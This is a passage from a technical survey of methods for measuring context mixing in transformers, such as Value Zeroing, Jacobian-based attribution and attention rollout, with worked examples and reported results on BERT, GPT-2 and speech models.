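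Deletion shows how the head would behave on a text without "great", while Value Zeroing shows how much "great" contributed to the head's output on the original text. Value Zeroing therefore relies on keeping attention within the layer fixed. It also puts the head in a state that never occurs in normal use, because 60% of the attention weight now falls on a vector of zeros. Zero may not be a neutral value either. If all value vectors share a constant component, zeroing one removes part of that component from the head's output, and this affects the score.

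Value Zeroing also leaves the residual connection in place, so a position's score for itself measures only its attention to itself, not what the residual connection carries over. Once the scores are rescaled to sum to one, a layer that barely mixes context can look the same as one that mixes a lot. The matrix shows which tokens a position drew on, but measuring how much context it mixed in still requires the mixing ratio or something like it.

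### Tests on grammatical agreement

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested the score on sentences in which one word, the cue, determines the correct answer. The sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of slightly different sentences in which only one sentence of each pair is grammatical. For example, BERT must choose between "do" and "does" in "The pictures of Martha … not disgust Anne", and the cue is "pictures". The data contain 4,276 sentences, covering agreement between subjects and verbs, between determiners and nouns, and between pronouns such as "themselves" and the nouns they refer to. Half of the sentences were used to fine-tune a second copy of BERT on the task, and the other half were the test set. The original model chose correctly in 96% of cases and the fine-tuned one in 99%.

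Because only the cue reveals the answer, a good score should weight it heavily at the hidden word's position. Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other context-mixing scores did, and it also did so in two related encoders, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. Vector lengths for attention alone did much better than raw weights, but adding the residual connection and normalization made the cue seem almost irrelevant.

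Part of that last result probably comes from how the test works. A score that includes the residual connection gives most of the total to the hidden word's own position, which leaves little for the cue, however much the cue matters compared with other context words. Value Zeroing avoids this penalty because it leaves out the residual connection's contribution. The information also may not travel straight from the cue to the hidden word. In the toy model from the first section, "cabinets" received the number of "key" through "to", so a correct score for layer 2 would have given "key" nothing. High weight on the cue makes a score plausible, but a faithful score could give the cue less weight in some layers.

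### What agreement with a probe can show

The paper's second test uses a probe that predicts from the hidden word's representation whether the word is singular or plural. Layers where the cue has a strong effect should also encode number well. The test measures this encoding by compression, the factor by which having the representations reduces the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to a receiver who trains a probe on the labels as they arrive. A value of 1 means the representations don't help. In the fine-tuned model, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value Zeroing also gave the cue more weight at these layers. The table shows the rank correlation, over layers, between compression and the weight on the cue.

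| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Vector lengths, attention and residual | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Vector lengths, whole attention block | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| ALTI, without combining layers | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |

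These correlations are weak evidence for ranking the methods. BERT has 12 layers, and a rank correlation across 12 independent points must be at least about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. Value Zeroing's correlation is barely above that threshold and only slightly higher than the one for vector lengths.

The two quantities are also mismatched, because a probe measures what has built up in a representation by a given layer, while Value Zeroing measures what that layer brings in. Once a representation contains the cue's grammatical number, the residual connection can preserve it, so the probe keeps succeeding in layers that bring in nothing new. Any score that tends to grow with depth therefore has an advantage in this test. It would be better to compare the weight on the cue with the *increase* in compression from one layer to the next.

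This also explains the gradient methods' strongly negative values, which the paper takes as evidence that gradients are unreliable for analysing single layers. The test takes the gradient of the final prediction with respect to each layer's representations. In early layers, the prediction still depends on the representation at the cue, because later layers still use it. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the representation at the hidden word's position, so the gradient at the cue is zero. Even a perfectly accurate gradient would therefore fall with depth as the probe's score rises. These gradients measure the information that later layers have yet to move from the cue, rather than the information a layer has just moved.

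Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to context. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) trained a similar probe on the text decoder of a speech recognition model in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. The probe identified a word's number very accurately even when the decoder's weights were random. They suggest that it simply recognised the word.

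### Sensitivity and the Jacobian

Each entry of the vector at one position can affect each entry of the vector at another. The Jacobian is the matrix of the rates at which each entry of the second vector changes with each entry of the first. In BERT-base, whose representations have 768 entries, the Jacobian for each pair of positions has 768 × 768 entries.

For one attention head, the Jacobian has a simple form. Let $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ be the head's weighted sum of value vectors at position $i$. If the representation at another position $j$ changes by a small vector $\delta$, then, leaving out normalization, the sum changes by approximately

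$$\Delta z_i \approx a_{ij}\left[\,\delta W_V \;+\; \frac{(\delta W_K)\cdot q_i}{\sqrt{d}}\,\big(v_j - z_i\big)\right]$$

where $W_K$ is the key matrix, $q_i$ is the query and $d$ is the number of entries in the query. The term $\delta W_V$ is the change in what the head copies. The other term, which *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025) also derives, appears because a change in the key alters the attention weights themselves. Frozen attention leaves it out.

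The formula also shows how saturation arises in a real model. When a head puts nearly all its weight on position $j$, $z_i$ is nearly equal to $v_j$, so the term for changing weights is close to zero. A small change to the key then has almost no effect on where the head attends, though a large one could redirect it completely.

Sensitivity also fails to account for vector length, because the term $a_{ij}\,\delta W_V$ does not depend on the length of $v_j$. As the previous section described, BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token, whose vectors are short. The separator then contributes little to the output, and removing it has little effect, but the head can still be highly sensitive to it. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects more generally that a gradient compares two vectors but ignores the size of the input vector.

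### Tracing representations back to input tokens

Brunner and colleagues obtained the sensitivity figures in the first section with a method called hidden token attribution, which uses the Jacobian to score input token $j$ by

$$c_{ij}^{l} = \frac{\left\|\partial x_i^{l} / \partial x_j^{0}\right\|}{\sum_k \left\|\partial x_i^{l} / \partial x_k^{0}\right\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The derivatives pass through every step up to layer $l$, so the method covers the feed-forward blocks and changes in the attention weights, and does not need frozen attention. It loses the sign of each effect. To tell whether a token pushed a decision up or down, one would multiply the gradient by the input vector, but Brunner and colleagues wanted only the amount of mixing.

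The analysis covered 408 sentence pairs from a collection of paraphrases, with 21,723 tokens in total. Excluding each token's effect at its own position, the nearest neighbours had the largest average effect at every depth, although distant tokens mattered relatively more in later layers. The exception was the token BERT places at the start of each text, which drew mainly on the words around the boundary between the two sentences. This makes sense because BERT's training included judging from this token whether the second sentence follows the first.

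On the same data, Brunner and colleagues studied token identifiability, which is whether a representation reveals the input token at its position. They trained a map from the representations at one layer to the input vectors and looked up the nearest input vector in the same text. Without a trained map, representations stayed close to their own input vectors up to about layer 4, after which the rate of correctly identified tokens fell steadily. The linear map described in the first section was trained on the last layer but did even better on most earlier layers. A map trained on layer 1 did poorly at layers 11 and 12, where it identified less than 70% of tokens correctly. The form in which BERT stores a token's identity therefore changes with depth.

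High identifiability is compatible with heavy mixing, because picking one token out of an average of 58 takes less than six bits of information, and a small part of a 768-entry vector can hold that much. The task is also easier because BERT's input vectors include a code for the token's position, so a map could find the right token by recovering its position alone. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since other researchers had found that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3.

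### Attention within a layer and attention to the input

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured how far context mixing misleads someone who reads a head's attention weights as attention to words in *Telling BERT's Full Story*. They ran BERT on 1,800 sentence pairs from MNLI, a collection for testing whether one sentence follows from another, and kept texts to at most 64 tokens to avoid non-unique attention weights. For each head, they applied hidden token attribution twice, once from the head's output back to the previous layer's representations and once back to the input tokens.

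The attributions closely matched the attention weights when measured against the previous layer, with an average correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads and above 0.7 in all but two. When the attributions were measured against the input, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

The close match within a layer is weaker validation of hidden token attribution than Pascual and colleagues take it to be, because $a_{ij}$ multiplies both terms in the formula for a head, so sensitivities should follow the weights almost automatically. The match confirms that the gradients are computed sensibly, but not that sensitivity is the right way to measure a contribution. The breakdown of this match over several layers is more informative, because the same method gives both results and only the starting point differs.

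Their data show how attention maps can mislead. Heads in BERT's early layers attend mostly to earlier words, and heads in later layers mostly to later words, which suggests that the model gathers the left context first and the right context afterwards. But when traced back to the input, the heads in later layers draw about equally on both sides, because the representations of later words already contain a good deal of the earlier words. Similarly, heads that attend mainly to the separator depend on tokens from all over the text, because the separator's representation has absorbed general context.

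The separator's short vectors matter for interpreting that finding, because hidden token attribution divides by the total and so gives a full set of shares even for a head that adds almost nothing to the output. It can show that what comes through the separator is general context, but not that the amount is large.

### Share and sensitivity in newer decoders

Computing a full Jacobian takes a lot of compute for a large model, because each entry of the output vector needs its own backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) needs only one pass because it measures how a single property of the output, chosen beforehand, responds to each input token. This property could be the score of a particular next word or the model's confidence. The method may miss effects on the output that don't change the chosen property.

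Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared shares and sensitivities in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open decoder. For the share-type score, they multiplied each attention weight on a token by the length of the vector the head adds from that token's position, averaged over all positions that attend to the token, and summed over heads. For the sensitivity score, they added up the sizes of the Jacobians from an input token to the model's output at every later position. Across 85 documents, the average rank correlation between the two scores was 0.635 after they adjusted for the tokens' positions in the text. It fell to 0.534 when they used attention weights alone for the share-type score, and to 0.022 when the two scores came from different documents.

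They explain the agreement with a single attention layer whose weights are frozen. Each head's Jacobian is then the attention weight times a fixed matrix, and the two scores match if the heads do not cancel one another and the token's vector has a typical length and direction. Cancellation was minor in the models they checked. At most, it made the heads' combined Jacobian 17% smaller than it would be if the heads acted in unrelated directions. The explanation does not cover the effect of many layers or of changing attention weights, which may account for some of the remaining disagreement.

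Maiorca and colleagues also computed the share-type score for 67 open models with up to 117 billion parameters. On average, each model's ranking of tokens correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the others. The choice of measure therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model, although some of the gap between 0.635 and 0.87 is probably noise, because the researchers estimated the Jacobians from random samples. The agreement between models is compatible with Pascual and colleagues' finding that attention weights in late layers are a poor guide to the input, because averaging over all heads and positions shows which tokens matter to a document as a whole and can hide large errors about which tokens matter at one position.

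Removal has been tested less on large decoders. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) applied Value Zeroing to the base versions of GPT-2 and BERT in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* and left larger models to future work. They used short biographies in which two to six words, such as "actress" and "her", reveal a person's gender, and had the models predict the last pronoun. BERT's representation of the pronoun drew mostly on the first cue, while GPT-2's drew mostly on the last. The last cue before the pronoun is also the nearest in these texts, so the result cannot separate a preference for late cues from a preference for close ones.

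To check whether the models used this information, Amirzadeh and colleagues replaced one token's value vector in one layer with the vector from a version of the text with the genders swapped, and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. This avoids the problem of what a zero vector means, because the model itself produced the replacement. It also limits the measurement to what differs between the two versions, mainly gender, whereas zeroing removes everything the token contributes. The two methods agreed on which cue mattered most, with one exception. When a biography's only cues were a first and a last name, zeroing ranked the last name higher, but GPT-2's prediction depended more on the first name. This makes sense because a surname rarely reveals gender, and it shows that a token can strongly affect a representation without affecting the prediction much.

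### Removal and sensitivity in speech models

Speech models allow a sharper test, because some French words sound the same in the singular and the plural. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), only "les" shows that the last word is "livres" and not "livre". Mohebbi and colleagues adapted Value Zeroing to 1,000 such recordings by zeroing all the slices of audio that belong to a word (about 19 per word on average). In the encoder-only model XLSR-53, the cue affected the ambiguous word most in the middle layers, notably layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. In Whisper, which has an encoder for the audio and a decoder that writes the text, the cue had little effect in most of the encoder's layers. The decoder relied instead on the cue word it had already written.

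They then removed the cue from the input, which provides an independent check on the layer scores. Silencing the cue in the audio greatly reduced the encoder-only models' confidence in the correct spelling but hardly affected Whisper's. Replacing the written cue with a placeholder sharply reduced Whisper's confidence. Value Zeroing had therefore correctly located the source of the information, at least in a task where only one word in the sentence determines the answer.

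Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, used both removal and sensitivity to measure how much of a recording a model draws on. They cut off everything outside a window around the slice of interest, because removing a single slice of audio would show little when its neighbours sound almost the same. In HuBERT, a 12-layer speech encoder, the representations barely changed once the window reached about two seconds on either side, although the recordings averaged 7.8 seconds. The Jacobian gave more detail, showing that sensitivity fell steeply with distance. The part of the sensitivity that came from outside the central slice grew from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levelled off, in HuBERT and two similar models.

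Cutting the audio produces an effect that can be verified, but it requires choosing the shape of the window. The Jacobian avoids that choice but describes only tiny, hypothetical changes. Meng and colleagues then limited HuBERT to 0.4 seconds of future audio. A probe's error rate in recognising speech sounds rose from 11.9% to only 12.5%, and to 13.7% when they also limited past audio to two seconds. The supervised models they trained for comparison used more context than HuBERT but had slightly higher error rates, so using more context does not by itself make a representation better.

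## Combining layers by multiplication: attention rollout

The measures in the last two sections each produce a table for a single layer. Scoring the input tokens for a prediction requires combining the tables of all layers. The best-known method is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. It turns each layer's attention weights into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Sarpong and Commey list it as one of two attribution methods that have become standard for transformers. The other, relevance propagation, passes the score of an answer backwards through the model.

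### The product and its paths

Consider a layer that has only attention heads and a residual connection, and suppose that the heads copy representations unchanged. Let $\bar A^l$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and let row $i$ of $X^l$ be the representation at position $i$. The layer then computes

$$X^{l} = X^{l-1} + \bar A^{l} X^{l-1} = (I + \bar A^{l})\,X^{l-1}$$

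where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $\bar A^l$ sums to one, so each row of $I + \bar A^l$ sums to two. Dividing by two gives the adjusted matrix

$$\hat A^{l} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 \bar A^{l}$$

whose rows sum to one again. The rollout of a model with $L$ layers is the product

$$R = \hat A^{L}\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}$$

and its entry $R_{ij}$ scores the effect of input token $j$ on the final representation at position $i$. The first layer stands on the right because it acts on the input first.

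Written out, the matrix multiplication is a sum over paths:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \hat A^{L}_{i\,k_{L-1}} \cdots \hat A^{2}_{k_2 k_1}\, \hat A^{1}_{k_1 j}$$

Each term is the product of the weights along one path, which starts at token $j$, is at position $k_1$ after the first layer, and ends at position $i$. In an encoder with 20 tokens and 12 layers, about 200 trillion paths connect a given input token to a given final position. Multiplying the matrices adds up the products for all these paths without listing them.

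The rows of $R$ also sum to one, so we can read their entries as probabilities. A random walk starts at position $i$ after the last layer and moves down one layer at a time, with the current position's row in each layer's matrix giving the probabilities for the next position. $R_{ij}$ is the probability that the walk ends at token $j$.

### A worked example

Take "key to cabinets" again, in a decoder with two layers that happen to have the same average attention weights.

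| | key | to | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights at "key" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weights at "to" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attention weights at "cabinets" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Adjusted weights at "key" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusted weights at "to" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Adjusted weights at "cabinets" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Three paths lead from the input token "key" to the final representation at "cabinets". The first stays at "key" in layer 1 and moves to "cabinets" in layer 2, which contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. The second goes through "to" and contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The third moves to "cabinets" in layer 1 and stays there, which contributes 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The total for "key" is 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.39 for "to" and 0.36 for "cabinets".

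These scores depend heavily on the residual connection's weight, which is one half here. In the next table, the attention weights are the same and only the residual weight changes.

| Residual weight | key | to | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

Each choice ranks a different token first. A weight of 0.8 is closer to measurements of BERT-base, where Kobayashi and colleagues found that other positions supply only 18.8% of an attention block's output on average. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls the assumption of equal contributions unjustified.

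Modarressi and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters in BERT. They replaced the fixed half with measured mixing ratios, so that position $i$ keeps a share of $1 - r_i$ and the other tokens split the remaining $r_i$ in proportion to their attention weights. They then compared the rollout scores with a gradient-based measure of each token's importance. With measured ratios, the average rank correlation rose from −0.24 to 0.19 on film reviews, from −0.05 to 0.27 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.13 to 0.53 on hate speech detection. Almost all of the improvement must come from the residual weight, because the relative attention weights between different tokens did not change. The gradient measure is open to dispute, but changes this large show that rollout is sensitive to the assumed residual weight.

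### From layer scores to an explanation

In the worked example, it is tempting to say that the model's choice of verb depended 25% on "key". That conclusion needs several premises:

1. A layer's score is the proportion of a representation's information that came from a given position.
2. The scores are never negative and sum to one at each position.
3. One can average the heads in a layer.
4. A position passes on its sources in fixed proportion, whichever part of its representation the next layer reads.
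5. The attention weights would stay the same if the tokens changed.
6. The final representation stands for the prediction.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived a formula that helps to check these premises. For a network with attention and residual connections but no feed-forward blocks, and leaving out constant vectors, the final representations are

$$X^{L} = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \big(P^{L}_{h_L}\cdots P^{1}_{h_1}\big)\, X^{0}\, \big(W^{1}_{h_1}\cdots W^{L}_{h_L}\big)$$

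Here $P_h^l$ is the matrix of attention weights for head $h$ and $W_h^l$ is the product of that head's value and output matrices. The sum runs over every path through the layers. At each layer, a path either goes through one head or bypasses the layer through the residual connection, in which case both matrices are the identity. The $P$ matrices on the left mix positions, and the $W$ matrices on the right transform the entries of each vector.

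Rollout keeps the matrices on the left and drops those on the right. This loses nothing if each of the $H$ heads in a layer only multiplies vectors by the scalar $1/H$. The sum then factorises into the product of the matrices $I + \bar A^l$, which equals $2^L R$. If the attention weights are also constants, the whole network is linear and rollout gives the exact coefficients of the input vectors, up to the factor $2^L$. In the worked example, the final vector at "cabinets" would be four times the sum of 0.25 times the vector for "key", 0.39 times the vector for "to" and 0.36 times its own. Even then, the coefficients don't quite measure each token's share of the final vector. If the vector for "key" were ten times as long as the others, it would dominate the sum despite having the smallest coefficient.

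In a real transformer, the matrices on the right differ from head to head. In the expanded rollout product, a path that uses $m$ heads and bypasses the other layers gets a weight of $2^{-L}H^{-m}$, regardless of its matrices. Rollout therefore gives the same credit to two paths with the same number of heads and the same attention weights, even if one carries a vector on unchanged and the other shrinks it to almost nothing.

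### Testing the premises

Proportions describe information less well than they describe a liquid, because two tokens can carry the same information. In "these keys", both words show that the phrase is plural, so a representation that draws on either word can contain all of that information. Scores that sum to one still divide the credit between the two words.

Non-negative scores that sum to one keep the product stable. If two positions each give themselves a score of 1.5 and each other a score of −0.5, each position's scores still sum to one, but the product over 12 identical layers has entries of about 2,048 and −2,048. However, non-negative scores cannot show that a token worked against the final result.

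Averaging over heads gives each head in a layer the same weight. In rollout, the Pythia head that carries most of the information about the subject's grammatical number could give the subject a weight of at most 1/16 in its layer, because the residual connection gets half of the total and eight heads share the rest. If the other heads attend elsewhere, rollout gives little weight to the link that matters most for the verb. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity. They also describe how to analyse a single head by multiplying its weights by the rollout of the layers below, but the heads in those layers are still averaged.

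The premise of fixed proportions is probably rollout's most serious weakness. After layer 1 of the worked example, the representation at "to" is 30% "key" and 70% "to". Suppose all its information about grammatical number comes from "key" and everything else comes from "to". The information that a layer 2 head moves from this position then comes entirely from "key" if the head reads only grammatical number, and entirely from "to" if it reads only the rest. Rollout assigns 30% to "key" in both cases. Value matrices pick out some parts of a representation and leave others, so this situation should be normal in trained models.

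Avoiding the premise requires far more than one number for each pair of positions. Every entry of an input vector can affect every entry of a final vector, so for BERT-base, with 768 entries per vector, an exact linear account needs about 590,000 numbers per pair. *TensorLens* (2026) replaces the matrix with a higher-order tensor, a table with more than two indices, that covers all parts of a transformer layer. Getting one score per token still requires choosing how to summarise the tensor.

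The fifth premise is that attention stays fixed when the tokens change, so the scores do not capture any effect of replacing "key" that comes from the heads attending elsewhere. A later section covers methods that account for how attention depends on the tokens.

The last premise fails whenever the model's output layer reads only part of the final representation. Ferrando and colleagues name this as a limitation of ALTI, which uses the same product. Because ALTI leaves out the classifier on top of the model, it cannot give separate explanations for different answers. The scores for "key to cabinets" are the same whether we want to explain why the model favoured "is" or why it gave "are" some probability. In a review that praises the food and complains about the service, words that pushed the model towards opposite verdicts can both score highly.

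### Paths that cancel

Two paths from the same token can carry opposite vectors, and the sum of their weights then suggests an effect that does not exist. A small change to the toy model shows this. Each vector has one entry for grammatical number and one for topic. "Key" starts as (1, 0), "to" as (0, 0) and "cabinets" as (0, 3). Each layer has one head, with residual connections but no normalization or feed-forward blocks.

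In layer 1, "to" and "cabinets" both attend entirely to "key", and the head copies its vector. "To" becomes (1, 0) and "cabinets" becomes (1, 3). In layer 2, "cabinets" attends entirely to "to", and the head copies that vector with its sign reversed. The final vector at "cabinets" is (1, 3) + (−1, 0) = (0, 3), the same as at the start. With the attention weights held fixed, replacing the vector for "key" with any other vector would not change this result.

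| Layer scores used in the product | Share of "key" at "cabinets" |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual counted as half | 50% |
| Vector lengths | 43% |
| ALTI | 25% |
| Actual contribution to the final vector | 0% |

Using vector lengths hardly helps, because they don't show that a part in layer 2 cancels a part from layer 1. ALTI does better because it gives no credit to the part of layer 2 that points away from the output, but it still credits "key" for the vector that this part removed. No method that reduces each layer to a table of non-negative numbers can reliably detect such cancellation, because it discards the signs before multiplying the tables.

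It is unclear how common this is in trained models. Maiorca and colleagues found little cancellation between heads, but they examined heads within a single layer, and the example needs two layers.

### How small amounts of mixing compound

The 8% calculated earlier, which uses the measured mixing ratio of 18.8% for every layer of BERT-base, is the weight of the single path that stays at the token's position throughout. The token's full rollout score would be somewhat higher, because it also includes paths that leave that position and later return.

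With the original assumption about residual connections, the average mixing ratio in BERT-base is 48.6%, and the path that never changes position keeps only 0.03% of the weight. If mixing is the same in every layer, a random walk through 12 layers changes position about 5.8 times at this ratio, compared with 2.3 times at a ratio of 18.8%. The usual version of rollout therefore gives most of its weight to paths that change position many times.

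Dong and colleagues found some evidence that short paths matter more. They trained small six-layer attention networks on three artificial tasks: memorising random labels for sentences, sorting letters, and finding which points lie on the outer edge of a set. After training, they computed the output from random samples of paths with a given number of attention steps. Paths with a single step reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Long paths may still be useful in language models, since these tasks are artificial and a path that predicts nothing on its own could help when combined with others.

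*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) makes a related objection about deep decoders. Signals weaken as they pass through many layers or across many tokens, so summing over all paths combines many weak signals and produces noisy scores. The small weight of each long path only partly limits this noise, because the number of paths grows so quickly with depth.

### Why long products make rows alike

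Multiplying by a matrix whose rows sum to one replaces each row of the earlier product with a weighted average of that product's rows. These averages differ less from each other than the original rows did, so the rows usually become more similar as more layers are multiplied. In the worked example, twelve identical layers would give "key" a share of 99% at "to" and 96% at "cabinets". In a decoder, the shared pattern tends to favour the first token, a bias the next section covers. In an encoder, it can favour any token. If every final position has nearly the same row, rollout can't explain why the model treats the positions differently.

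The representations themselves can also become alike, which researchers call rank collapse. Dong and colleagues proved that it happens very fast in networks made only of attention, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. Let $\rho_l$ be the distance between the representations after layer $l$ and the nearest set of identical vectors. For one head per layer, they showed that

$$\rho_L \le \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt d}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \rho_0^{\,3^L}$$

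where $d$ is the number of entries in a query and $\beta$ limits the size of the head's matrices. If $4\beta/\sqrt d$ equals 1 and the initial distance is 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. A product of fixed matrices would shrink the distance at a steadier rate. The difference arises because similar representations produce similar queries and keys, which makes the attention weights more alike from position to position and speeds up the mixing. Frozen attention would miss this feedback.

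Residual connections can prevent the collapse, since one path always bypasses every head and delivers the original vector. When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, the representations quickly became almost identical, which did not happen with the connections in place. The feed-forward blocks did not seem to help in this test, although their inputs were unlike any in training. In theory, they can slow the collapse, but layer normalization cannot.

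Rollout includes the residual connection but handles it differently than the model does. The model adds a head's output to the vector already at a position, and that vector stays intact if the head writes to entries that were empty. Rollout averages the two, so the original vector loses half its weight in every layer. Adding and averaging give the same result up to a constant factor if heads only copy, but with ordinary heads the results differ, and the rows of the rollout can converge while the representations stay distinct.

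Measurements on transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and health variables illustrate the gap. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured how similar the rows are with the Dobrushin coefficient

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

which is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some two rows have nothing in common. They proved that each row differs from the average row by a total of less than $2\kappa(R)$. For rollouts averaged over the test data, the coefficient fell from 0.17 in models with 3 layers to 0.0000015 in models with 20. The models' accuracy barely changed, with both depths explaining about 69% of the variation in age.

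Most of that fall seems to come from the assumed residual weight. If the attention matrix in every layer had identical rows, the coefficient would be exactly $2^{-L}$, which is 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.00000095 for 20. The measured values are close to these. Raising the residual weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would give $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.012, for the same 20 attention matrices, so the near-perfect agreement between rows is weak evidence of how much the models mix context.

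Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives an extreme example with two tokens that attend only to each other. Their attention rows are completely different, yet every entry of the adjusted matrix is 0.5, so its rows are identical after one layer. With a residual weight of 0.8, the rows would be (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Rola also tested the large version of DINOv2, a 24-layer image model. Its rollout, averaged over 512 images, had a coefficient of 0.0022, as if every patch of an image ended up with almost the same mixture, though averaging over images lowers this number somewhat. DINOv2's patch representations can still be used to outline objects and estimate depth, which would be impossible if they were interchangeable. Rola concludes that parts of the network outside the rollout must keep them distinct.

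Similar rows are less of a problem when a model averages all its final representations before predicting, as the age-prediction models do. The average row is then the natural summary, and it changed with training. Its total distance from a uniform row was about 0.02 in untrained models and 0.13 to 0.16 in trained ones. Biccari and colleagues used this row to rank the variables and compared the ranking with one from a gradient-based attribution. The two rankings shared three to five of their top six variables on average, but their rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero at every depth. They regard rollout only as a description of how attention spreads, not as a faithful attribution or a causal explanation.

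### The original experiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on the six-layer encoder from the first section, which predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared rollout with raw attention weights and with attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the blank-out score and with the gradient of the output. It also includes a test on DistilBERT, a six-layer compressed version of BERT, trained to judge whether film reviews are positive.

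| Test | Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| | Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| | Flow | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Film reviews, gradients | Raw attention | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| | Rollout | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
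| | Flow | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

For the verb task, rollout is far better than the last layer's attention weights, with a correlation of 0.71 instead of 0.29. This is good evidence that last-layer weights are misleading and that tracing attention back to the input helps. But the raw weights in layer 1 reach 0.69, so they rank the tokens about as well as multiplying all six layers does.

In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity matrix. This gives at least half of the total score to the special token that the classifier uses for its prediction, and halves the scores of all other tokens, which leaves their order unchanged. Moving that one token to the top of the ranking must therefore account for the whole drop in the rollout score from 0.69 to 0.32. Some of the later rise from 0.32 to 0.71 is then probably a recovery from this effect, because the token's score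 for itself shrinks with each multiplication.

The results on film reviews are much weaker. All three methods have correlations between 0.08 and 0.14 in every layer shown, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 between reviews, and the test used only 100 reviews. In the last layer, rollout's correlation is 0.04 higher than raw attention's. The verb task may have favoured rollout, because the model was small and trained only for that task, and one word usually determines the answer.

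Individual examples were also hard to interpret. For "the article on NNP large systems" (NNP stands in for a rare name), the model correctly chose a singular verb, and both rollout and flow gave high scores to "article" and to the misleading plural, "systems". In a sentence the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a noun that was not the subject, which Abnar and Zuidema suggest can explain the error. But "systems" also scored highly in the sentence the model got right, so a high score for the wrong noun does not by itself distinguish errors from correct answers. In two sentences where BERT filled in "his" or "her", rollout matched BERT's choice in one and flow matched it in both.

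Abnar and Zuidema present the methods as tools for visualization and debugging, and warn that approximating the flow of information with attention weights requires many simplifying assumptions. They observe that rollout follows the weights more strictly than attention flow does, but that this does not make it more accurate. They tested the methods only on encoders. For decoders, they recommend first correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

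### Better layer scores in the same product

The multiplication does not require attention weights, and later researchers applied it to other matrices. Ferrando and colleagues multiply ALTI scores, and Modarressi and colleagues multiply GlobEnc scores. Both measures already include the residual connection, so there is no need to add an identity matrix or assume a weight for the connection. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* multiplies Value Zeroing scores. These exclude the residual connection's contribution, so the product either lacks it or needs an assumed weight for it.

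The result of multiplying layers depends heavily on the quality of the layer scores. On film reviews, Modarressi and colleagues found that, without the residual, the product of attention weights had a rank correlation of −0.11 with their gradient measure, and the product of vector lengths had one of 0.44. GlobEnc reached 0.77. Multiplying also helped once the scores were good. GlobEnc's scores for the last layer alone had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.77 for the product over all 12 layers.

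Most of this gain had appeared by halfway through the model, where the product had a correlation of 0.74. Modarressi and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT identifies the decisive tokens in its first few layers and later makes only small adjustments. The correlation may also level off because the rows of the product become alike. Once all rows are the same, multiplying by any later layer's matrix leaves them unchanged, so a ranking that stops changing is weak evidence that the model has stopped using new tokens.

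## Flows and routes through the layers, and the bias towards early tokens

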